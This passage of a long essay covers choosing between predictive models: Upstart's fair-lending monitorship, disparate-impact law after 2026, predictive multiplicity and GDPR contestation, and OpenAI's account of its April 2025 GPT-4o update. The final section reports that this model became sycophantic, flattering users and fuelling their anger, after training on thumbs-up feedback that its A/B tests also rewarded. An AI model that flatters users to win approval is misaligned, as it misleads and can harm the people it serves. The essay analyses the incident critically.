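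Upstart never had to decide about Model 2, because it updated its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor did not want to recommend a replacement for a model no longer in use, so it recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current and future models. The Fourth Report adds that, because of the update, nobody had checked Model 2 against the fifth condition. An outside search that takes more than a year will often finish after the model has been replaced, because companies may retrain models every few months. A rule that applies at each update avoids this problem, but the company then has to do the searching, and both sides have to agree on what counts as good enough.

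### The impasse

They didn't agree. The dispute was about the first condition, and it came down to which uncertainty to measure.

Upstart estimates a model's error by *cross-validation*. It divides its past loans into equal parts, called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the remaining one, and repeats this until it has tested on every fold. The model's score is the average of these errors. The monitor did this with five folds and calculated a standard error of 10 points for the baseline's average. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 68% chance that the average on similar data would be within 10 points of the one Upstart reported. The monitor called this range the *uncertainty interval* and proposed accepting any alternative whose average error fell inside it.

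Upstart instead measures the difference in accuracy between two models on each of at least fifteen folds, then tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. It already used this test to decide whether a new model was better than the current one. It would accept a less discriminatory alternative only if the test did not show that the alternative was less accurate.

Some invented figures show why the two rules can disagree. Here the alternative's error is 8 points higher on average:

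| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 972 | 986 | 1,000 | 1,014 | 1,028 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Alternative | 982 | 988 | 1,008 | 1,028 | 1,034 | 1,008 | 10 |
| Difference | 10 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Both models do badly on the fifth fold, perhaps because it contains more unusual borrowers. Because they share this bad luck, the difference between them has a much smaller standard error. The rules then give these results:

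| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor's interval, 5 folds | 8 is less than 10 | Accept |
| Monitor's interval, 15 folds | 8 is more than about 5 | Reject |
| Upstart's paired test | 8 is four times the standard error of 2 | Reject |

The second row matters because the monitor calculated that using fifteen folds, as Upstart did, would narrow the interval to about 5 points. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would have passed with either interval, but only narrowly with the fifteen-fold one.

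The monitor's interval measures how much the baseline's own score might vary. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had deployed the baseline knowing that its error could be 10 points higher than expected, so Upstart must consider that level of performance acceptable. It would then be hard to argue that an alternative likely to perform at the same level could not meet the same need.

To support this, it trained a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline on two of five parts of the data. This suggests that a gap measured during development can shrink in later use. But this was one test on one quarter's loans, and the monitor had used data through early 2021 to decide which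 variables the alternative should leave out, so information from the test period may have helped the alternative.

The interval is a questionable measure of how much accuracy a lender should give up. If the baseline's error could plausibly be anywhere from 990 to 1,010, the alternative's could be from 998 to 1,018. These ranges overlap, but a bad year that makes the baseline 10 points worse will probably make the alternative about 10 points worse too. Upstart's willingness to accept bad luck doesn't show that it would also accept a steady loss of 8 points. The interval also depends on how the tester divides the data. In the example, going from five folds to fifteen reversed the result, though neither model had changed. The monitor considered the 5-point interval too narrow, because repeated divisions of the same loans are not independent evidence. A lender with little data would have a wider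 interval than a lender with a lot, and so would have to accept larger losses of accuracy, which is hard to justify.

Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether the alternative is really less accurate. In the example, the alternative clearly is less accurate, since it does worse on every fold. But the test doesn't measure whether the difference is large enough to matter. With enough data, Upstart would reject an alternative for a loss of a tenth of a point, because the loss would be statistically significant, while an alternative that lost 20 points might pass if there were very little data. The test may also make small differences look more certain than they are, because the folds are not independent of one another.

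The monitor's main objection was that, in practice, a lender will rarely adopt a less discriminatory model if any measurable loss in performance is enough to reject it. Developers tune a baseline to do well on one measure, so a model that also has to reduce disparities will usually do slightly worse on that measure. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on having the most accurate predictions possible and that investors are very sensitive to accuracy. Yet it generally updated its own model only if the new one was at least one point better, because updates are costly.

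A *non-inferiority trial*, used in drug research, would separate the two questions. Researchers first decide how much less effective a new drug may be, then check whether the evidence rules out a larger loss. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the alternative's loss runs from about 2.4 to 13.6 points. A lender that had set its limit at 15 points would accept the alternative, and one that had set it at 10 would need more evidence. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the lender can discuss it in terms of money. On the pessimistic assumption that the baseline was right, a loss of 8 points would reduce the funders' expected profit by about 6% if costs rose roughly in proportion to error, as they did between Models 2 and 4.

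Some lenders already do something similar. The monitor described firms that rebuild a model only if a standard performance measure worsens by more than 5%, and use the same threshold to judge alternatives. This prevents a lender from rejecting a fairer model over a loss in performance that it would tolerate in an ageing one.

By the time the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tested for disparate impact before every update, searched for alternatives when the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, and applied the other four conditions. It also told the monitor that it had developed a more effective search method, in which a second model detects disparities and pushes the first to reduce them. Because of the cost, it planned to use this method for approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the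 method worked.

The parties described the outcome differently in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). Upstart's head of government affairs said its measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. The Legal Defense Fund's lawyer said the result showed the need for more guidance from regulators. Upstart had accepted a forum that could question it and judge its model in unusual detail, but it could still refuse the change that would have reduced accuracy.

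### What a search can prove

The monitor's search could find a better model but could not show that no better one existed. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun addressed this in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their method looks for the linear classifier with the smallest disparity among those that meet fixed performance limits, such as a maximum share of good borrowers refused. It either returns a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear classifier within those limits would reduce the disparity.

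A certificate of this kind would help a lender that had searched in good faith. It covers only linear models and the data and limits used in the search, so a boosted model might still do better. Someone also has to choose the limits, so the method would not have settled the argument between Upstart and the monitor. They could have used it to see how much each limit would disadvantage Black applicants, at least among linear models.

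In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas considered whether such an algorithm can be defined purely numerically. The difficulty is that an alternative can be written with hindsight. Suppose the lender refused 40 Black applicants who would have repaid. A critic could write a rule that copies the lender's model but approves those 40 people. This rule is more accurate and less discriminatory on past data, but it offers no improvement for new applicants. An alternative must therefore be tested on data that was not used to create it, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

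They also show that the search is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is a weak excuse for a lender that found nothing, because the proof concerns the worst case and they present evidence that simple searches often work well in practice. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an earlier version of their paper, points out that an alternative that meets the lender's needs and narrows the gap can still leave borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. For instance, a lender could narrow a gap by approving people who are likely to default, which would damage their credit. The monitor looked into this risk and found that Model 2 was about as good as the baseline at identifying defaulters.

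### The law since July 2026

The legal basis for the third step is now weaker. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The effects test is another name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion is still illegal if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

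The federal regulator therefore no longer asks a lender why it passed over a less discriminatory model for an unsecured personal loan of the kind Upstart arranges. The Act has not changed. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), explains that a borrower can still bring such a claim but would have to persuade the court that the bureau has misread the Act. Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

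Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the bureau's process for adopting it was inadequate, for example because it allowed only 32 days for comments. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor. In October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community-development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the Upstart agreement, and the NCLC represent them.

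Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that people can sue for disparate impact under the Act. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't overturn the Court's reading of the statute.

State law still covers some of what the federal rule no longer does. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company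 had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and set up written procedures for overseeing them. The concern about colleges closely resembles the one that led to the Upstart monitorship. Because the case ended in a settlement rather than a court ruling, it doesn't establish how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model.

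New Jersey adopted a detailed regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it the following September. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that, according to the association, businesses in housing and home lending now have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative did not exist. That would move the burden at the third step from the plaintiff to the lender. Lenders would then have a strong reason to search for alternatives and keep the results, but they could rarely prove that none existed, since even the certificates of Gillis and colleagues cover only linear models. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero wrote.

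### For and against the federal change

The bureau argues mainly that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, has no language that provides for disparate impact, according to the law firm WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on words in the Fair Housing Act that refer to the consequences of an action and not only to the actor's state of mind, whereas the credit statute simply forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The bureau also notes that the Court has never allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Consumer Finance Monitor also supports the bureau's position. Its *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*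 (2026) calls the earlier approach well-intentioned but says it often went beyond the statute's clear language.

Opponents point to the Act's history. The NCLC cites reports by both houses of Congress from the 1970s saying the effects test should apply to credit. Regulators read the Act that way for nearly fifty years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. The NCLC also argues that the Supreme Court found disparate impact in similar wording in employment law. This argument is weaker, because the employment statute also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the credit statute has no such clause. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact,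 and either side could plausibly win.

People also disagree about what the third step makes lenders do. In its New Jersey suit, the Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make choices with race in mind, which federal law forbids. None of the models in the monitor's search takes race as an input, but the monitor did use race when it compared how they would treat Black applicants. The monitor defends this on the grounds that every applicant then faces the same rule, and that lenders have long added or dropped variables on the basis of such comparisons. This defence seems right when the alternative is about as accurate as the baseline, since the lender must pick some model and accuracy gives it little reason to prefer either. It is less convincing when the alternative narrows a gap but is much less accurate, as with Model 4.

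A rule against only intentional discrimination avoids that difficulty but covers few choices between models. A developer who picks the model with the highest AUC usually does so without any group in mind, and the disparity is a side effect that nobody measured. Such a rule also gives lenders a reason not to measure disparities, because a lender that finds its own Model 2 and deploys the baseline anyway has a document that a plaintiff could cite as evidence of intent.

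## How the people affected could contest the choice

A borrower whom the lender refuses could complain that the decision about her is wrong, or that the lender should have chosen a different model. The two complaints need different evidence and lead to different remedies:

| | "This decision about me is wrong" | "This model should not have been chosen" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can bring it | The refused applicant | A regulator, an association, or applicants who have a legal claim against the choice itself |
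| Before whom | The lender's own reviewer, then an ombudsman, data-protection authority or court | A regulator or court, or an internal board with power over the model |
| Main evidence | Her data and circumstances, and what the model made of them | The rejected candidates, the criteria and the results for everyone |
| Possible remedy | A new decision, perhaps compensation | A different model, a fresh look at past refusals, a fine |

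Discrimination law has been the main route to the second complaint, but it helps only people who can show a disparity between protected groups.

Winning one complaint doesn't settle the other. In the earlier example with ten borrowers, the baseline model M1 refuses person 5, who would have repaid. If she wins the first complaint, she gets a loan and M1 stays in use. If she persuades a court that the lender should have used M3, she also qualifies, but persons 4, 6 and 9 no longer do, though two of them would have repaid and none of them took part in the dispute. Whoever hears the second complaint has to consider everyone the model affects, which a complaints desk cannot do.

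### What makes a decision wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking *recourse*. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to refuse her and wants to know what to do differently, such as pay off $3,000 of debt. An applicant who contests the refusal thinks it was a mistake and wants evidence to overturn it.

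They judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards, of which the lender has two. It wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively incorrect* if the applicant would have repaid. But the lender can't see the future, so it has also adopted a rule for acting on probabilities. If p(x) is the true probability that someone with facts x repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts, the *epistemically correct* decision is to

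approve if p(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

For this lender τ is 80%, because it refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. The lender doesn't know p(x) either, only a model's estimate of it based on recorded facts that may contain errors.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 23% chance of default, and the lender refuses her because that is above its cutoff. If only 18% of people whose details match hers would default, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, because the lender has misapplied its own cutoff. If 23% is accurate but she is one of the 77% who would repay, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

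A lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own standards, which matters because most disputes never reach a court. Relying on those standards also limits the theory. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes about the standards themselves, such as whether a 20% cutoff is too strict or whether AUC was the wrong measure for comparing models, so their account mainly concerns the first complaint.

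### Why an explanation is rarely enough

Selbst and Barocas hoped that people could use explanations, together with their intuitions, to spot bad rules. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, for three common kinds of explanation, a conflict between the explanation and a person's intuition shows only that the model is wrong about someone whose facts are similar to the applicant's, even if the intuition is correct.

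Suppose the lender gives the applicant a *counterfactual explanation* by telling her that it would have approved her with $3,000 less debt. She replies that this difference is too small to matter, and that she should get the same answer as someone who owes $3,000 less. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other person rather than refusing her.

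Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data. The formula might show that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. If that is absurd and the formula fits well, some of the model's estimates for people like her must be wrong. This is even weaker evidence, because an estimate can be wrong without putting anyone on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the cutoff is below 23%, a model that estimates a 23% chance of default when the truth is 26% is still right to refuse the applicant. The results for *anchors*, sets of facts that are nearly always enough to produce the model's decision, are similar to those for counterfactuals.

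A model's error on a similar case is a better reason to question the choice of model than to reverse one refusal, because most models are wrong about some people. If the deployed model gives applicants higher scores for requesting larger loans and a runner-up with the same AUC doesn't, a regulator could fairly ask why the lender chose the first. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had a similar fault, and doctors had reason to reject it without showing that it had misjudged any particular patient.

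Freiesleben and colleagues identify better evidence for an individual complaint, such as an error in the data. For example, the lender may have used a court judgment against someone with the same name. They want applicants to see the facts the lender used and to have *what-if access*, the ability to check what the model would predict from a limited number of other inputs. If the model approves the applicant once the facts are corrected, the lender can deny that the rejection was a mistake only by questioning its own model.

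Another kind is *overruling evidence*, facts that the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision maker with the best possible predictions makes no more mistakes on average, and possibly fewer, when it uses additional evidence. The lender's models are not the best possible, though. Applicants will also mostly submit evidence that helps them, so a reviewer would have to allow for what they leave out.

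### Seventy models refuse and thirty approve

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which links the two complaints, since the applicant uses the rejected models to attack the decision about her. Freiesleben and colleagues consider models that come from the same selection process and differ only in choices that the process leaves open, such as the random seed. If a is the share of such models that would approve a particular applicant, then

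probability that a randomly drawn model decides wrongly about her ≥ the smaller of a and 1 − a

Here "wrongly" has the epistemic sense, and the theorem assumes that the lender has recorded her facts correctly. For the proof, suppose the lender draws 100 models, of which 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. The 70 are wrong if approval is the right answer, and the 30 are wrong if refusal is. At least 30% of the models therefore misjudge her, whichever answer is right.

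The theorem doesn't establish a 30% chance that the applicant's refusal was a mistake, which is what she would like to prove. The 30% describes models drawn from the process, but only one model decided her case. If refusal was the right answer, that model was among the 70 that got it right. Calculating the chance of a mistake requires knowing how much evidence each model's vote provides. If the models erred independently, each were right 60% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a 70–30 split would make the odds about eleven million to one that refusal was right. Models trained on the same loans share many of their errors, so the real odds would be far lower, but the split alone isn't enough to work out how much lower.

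Most of the 100 models still reject her application. A lender could reply that it will decide by a majority vote of all 100 from now on, and her application would be rejected again.

The lender chose the model with the highest AUC rather than drawing one at random. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the bound doesn't apply if the lender has good reason to regard its model as superior. A lead of 0.001 in AUC is hardly such a reason, so the assumption of a random draw is roughly right for the lender's thirteen top models. The lender could answer her with a documented reason for its choice, but that reason would have to bear on accuracy. A smaller gap between men and women, for example, would be a respectable reason to prefer a model, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to be right about her.

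The result also depends on who defines the process. The lender could define it so narrowly that its models rarely conflict, while an applicant allowed to search for models herself could probably find one that approves her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the set to be a random sample of plausible, high-performing models, assembled without looking at her data. A regulator could enforce this, but it would have to decide what counts as plausible.

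A small sample works against the applicant because it tends to understate how much the models disagree about her. If the process would produce models that split evenly on her case, the smaller side in a sample of ten would average only 38%, since chance usually makes one side larger.

People close to the cutoff would gain most, while someone whom all 100 models wrongly refuse, perhaps because they share a flaw, gets a bound of zero. The bound also doesn't reflect how widely the models' estimates vary. Suppose two applicants both face a 70–30 split, but the estimates for the first all lie between 19% and 21%, while those for the second range from 5% to 45%. The first is a marginal risk by every model's estimate, and the lender loses little by deciding either way. The second applicant's risk is much less certain, so that applicant could gain much more from a review that looks at new evidence.

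Some of these objections have a good reply. The lender's cutoff reflects how much risk of default it accepts, but the lender has never said that it also accepts a 30% chance of putting people like her on the wrong side of that cutoff. She can reasonably ask whether it does. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that such conflict can be enough to overturn a decision. For a 70–30 split, the theorem gives her a stronger case for demanding a review than for demanding the loan.

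### Reasons that change with the model

An applicant who can't learn how the other models would have treated her may have to rely on the lender's explanation alone, and that explanation also depends on the model the lender chose. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) measures how much explanations change between models that perform almost equally well.

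The researchers used three public datasets, on missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency on loans, and car-insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, using three seeds for each of 408 combinations of algorithm and settings, and kept the 36 models with the best validation AUC. They also trained the best combination 100 more times, changing only the seed. They then used *Shapley values* to explain each model's predictions for 1,000 people. These values divide a prediction among the facts behind it. Each fact's value is the average change in the prediction when that fact is added to different combinations of the others. A positive value means the fact raised the person's predicted risk.

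The table gives the chance that two models' explanations for the same person would conflict, using one of the two tested versions of the method.

| Conflict between two models | Card payments | Delinquency | Insurance claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three most important facts, or their directions, differ (36 best models) | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| The same (100 seeds) | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| One of the five most important facts changes direction (36 best models) | 55% | 29% | 24% |
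| The same (100 seeds) | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |

The decisions themselves were much more stable. If a company accepted half of its applicants, two models disagreed about 4% to 13% of them. In two of the datasets, disagreement about a person's risk was almost unrelated to disagreement about the reasons. An applicant whom every candidate model would reject might therefore get a different reason depending on which model the company used.

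Some of the counted changes of direction were mild. Brunet and colleagues counted a change if the fact was among the top five for either model, so its effect in the other model may have been close to zero. But some changes were substantial. For one person in the card-payment data, a past payment record was among the main reasons for the prediction under some models and had the opposite effect under others, although the models estimated similar risks.

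Retraining a model also weakens recourse. If a lender tells an applicant to pay off $3,000 of debt and then retrains its model, the lender may still refuse her under the new model. Brunet and colleagues point out that an explanation may have little value without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use. They also want companies to make clear that an explanation is about one particular model.

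### What laypeople want

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople how institutions should handle such disagreements. They first had 199 people rate 18 uses of AI by how much was at stake and how uncertain the outcome was. They then picked eight, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline seat upgrades, for the main survey, which received 358 usable responses from US adults.

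Each participant read about multiplicity, passed a comprehension check and considered one of the eight uses. They rated the AI system's fairness on four seven-point questions. They then learned that a second system agreed with human experts as often as the first did but made different decisions, and they rated the first system again. The average rating did not change significantly. Ratings of the system's outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system at all rose by 0.13.

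Participants then made eight choices, each between two methods for handling cases where the two systems disagreed. Some methods carried a small extra cost. Participants chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and a random outcome 27.9% of the time. They were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model, but disliked keeping the original model and ignoring the disagreement. Giving the bad outcome to everyone the systems disagreed about was the only option about as unpopular as a random outcome. The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were higher.

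The survey probably overstates how much people would like human review in practice. Participants could judge the AI systems only by how often they agreed with human experts, which makes the experts look like the source of the right answers. They were also only imagining the situation, and nobody told them that their own result depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that fairness ratings would fall if people were told this. The dislike of random outcomes is harder to dismiss, because most participants preferred almost any alternative, even though philosophers have recommended random outcomes as the fairest solution.

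### The European right to contest

European law gives people a right that matches the first complaint fairly well. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

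Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain it. The duties can therefore apply to the company that chose the scoring model, even if the applicant has never dealt with that company.

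The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, can't establish that a decision was wrong. A company could therefore comply with the ruling without giving the customer the evidence she needs to use her right to contest the decision.

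Neither ruling gives her a clear right to know why the lender chose the model. The words "actually applied" point to the deployed model, and a lender doesn't apply the models it rejects to anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues argue for a broader reading, based on the call in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, for measures to minimise the risk of errors. They infer that people should arguably learn how uncertain the decision about them was, including how much near-equal models disagree. That would be sensible policy, but a recital alone can't create a duty, and no court has adopted this reading. The applicant would have a stronger case if the lender took a vote among several models or picked one at random for each case, because the other models would then be part of the procedure it applied to her. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation where the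 Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, but that explanation, too, is of the system's role in the decision.

People may have more success complaining to a data-protection authority, which can order a company to hand over the information the authority needs for an investigation. That could include a record of how the company chose the model. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. People can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, which suits a dispute about a model that affects thousands of people. The person who complained might still see only the authority's conclusion.

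Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company can't refuse to disclose information just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. A national law can't replace this weighing with a rule that secrecy always comes first. The weighing may favor disclosing evidence about model selection. If the lender tells an applicant that six of its thirteen best models would have approved her, a competitor learns almost nothing. The models' weights would reveal far more, and so could unlimited what-if queries, because someone could use enough of them to reconstruct much of a model.

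These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group, the national governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from 21 May, still covered when a company may automate a decision about a contract, and discussed whether it may do so even if a human could have made the decision.

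The same draft raised the idea that a company should use the "less intrusive" of several equally effective automated solutions. This is close to a rule for choosing between models, but intrusiveness presumably concerns how much a model draws on people's private lives. Such a rule could count against a model that uses social-media data when an equally accurate one doesn't, but it wouldn't distinguish between two models that use the same data and differ only in their random seed.

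EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides agree.

### What a successful challenge could lead to

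Suppose the applicant with the 70–30 split persuades the lender that the first model alone shouldn't decide her case. Article 22 provides *human review* as a remedy, and the survey's participants preferred it. It helps her only if the reviewer has the authority to approve her and can consider evidence besides the model's score, such as her payslips and the fact that 30 models would have approved her.

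Having people review every case in which the models disagree could be expensive. Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate that near-equal decision trees disagreed about 69.4% of the people in the COMPAS data, and they note that sending so many cases to humans would cancel the savings from automation. They suggest using an ensemble first and sending people only the cases that remain unclear. But they also warn that an ensemble can hide the disagreement, which makes the system harder to challenge. The lender would therefore have to keep a record of how each model voted. Reviewing cases only when applicants ask costs less, but applicants who don't know that the models disagreed have less reason to ask.

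With *abstention*, somebody still has to decide the applicant's case, and Meyer and colleagues point out that leaving a loan application undecided in effect refuses it. Abstention helps an applicant who needs the money this month only if a person takes up her case by a deadline, or if the lender approves any application it hasn't decided in time.

*Randomisation* would give her a 30% chance of approval if the lender drew one of the 100 models for her case. Randomising makes more sense across a whole market, as Black and colleagues suggested. If five lenders each drew independently from models that split 70–30 against her, she would have about an 83% chance of at least one approval. For a single lender, it adds mistakes whenever the majority is more often right than wrong. If refusal is right for 70% of applicants with such a split, always refusing them misjudges 30%, while drawing a model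 for each misjudges 42%. A random draw also leaves her little to contest, since the lender can only tell her that it went against her. The lender would have to record each draw, or she could keep applying until one approved her.

*Reopening the selection* is the only one of these remedies that addresses the second complaint. The lender would compare its candidate models again with the objection in mind and perhaps deploy a different one. It could then offer loans to people whom the old model had refused and the new one would approve. Existing borrowers would keep their loans, so the people harmed by the change would be future applicants whom only the old model would have approved. One 70–30 split does not justify refusing them, because every near-equal model will have splits of its own.

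A pattern of successful appeals would be a better reason to reopen the choice. If reviewers kept reversing refusals of self-employed applicants, for example, and a runner-up model would have approved most of them, the lender would have evidence about the model as well as about those applicants. A selection record could state in advance how many reversals should reopen the choice. Loans granted on appeal would also give the lender repayment records for people the model had refused, which it otherwise never gets. People who appeal are not typical of everyone the model refuses, but the lender could check which candidate model had predicted their repayment most accurately before it chose again.

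## Choices between general-purpose AI models: releases, leaderboards and routers

People who use a chatbot may not notice when the company replaces one version with another, whereas a refused borrower knows that a lender made a decision about her. The replacement can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two. The versions are *general-purpose models*, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything, so companies have no single score like the lender's AUC for choosing between them. Companies seldom explain why they released one version rather than another. OpenAI did so in unusual detail in 2025, after a release went wrong.

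### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

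OpenAI wrote in a short post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Reward signals rate a model's answers during training, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that rate highly. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

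The update then went through the usual checks:

| Check before release | What OpenAI learned |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality | Results generally looked good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
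| Specific test for sycophancy | The release process had none |

Some testers had misgivings about an OpenAI update that had good results. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI uses such tests to measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs-up, and it had just trained the model partly on those clicks. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they came from a source not used in training.

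OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Previously, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

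OpenAI's May account covers much of what a selection record should contain, including the criteria, a summary of the results, testers' objections and the reason for overriding them. It leaves out the scores, the number of testers who objected and the names of the decision-makers. It also compares the update only with the version already in use, so readers don't learn whether OpenAI had other candidates, such as the same update without the thumbs-up signal.

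The account is harder to judge because OpenAI wrote it after the failure. Once the model is known to be sycophantic, a tester's remark that it felt slightly off looks like a clear warning. But if testers make such remarks before every launch, overruling them in April was an ordinary decision that happened to turn out badly. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 in the post but gives its reasons for only one, so outsiders can't compare them. To its credit, OpenAI admitted a mistake that it could have blamed entirely on its tests. But if a company explains its choices only after visible failures, it never has to explain the poor choices that nobody noticed.

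OpenAI's release notes describe later updates. In a note from 10 February 2026, for instance, OpenAI told users to expect more measured and grounded answers from GPT-5.2 Instant, but it did not explain there why it preferred this version to the alternatives.

### Safety tests as a filter

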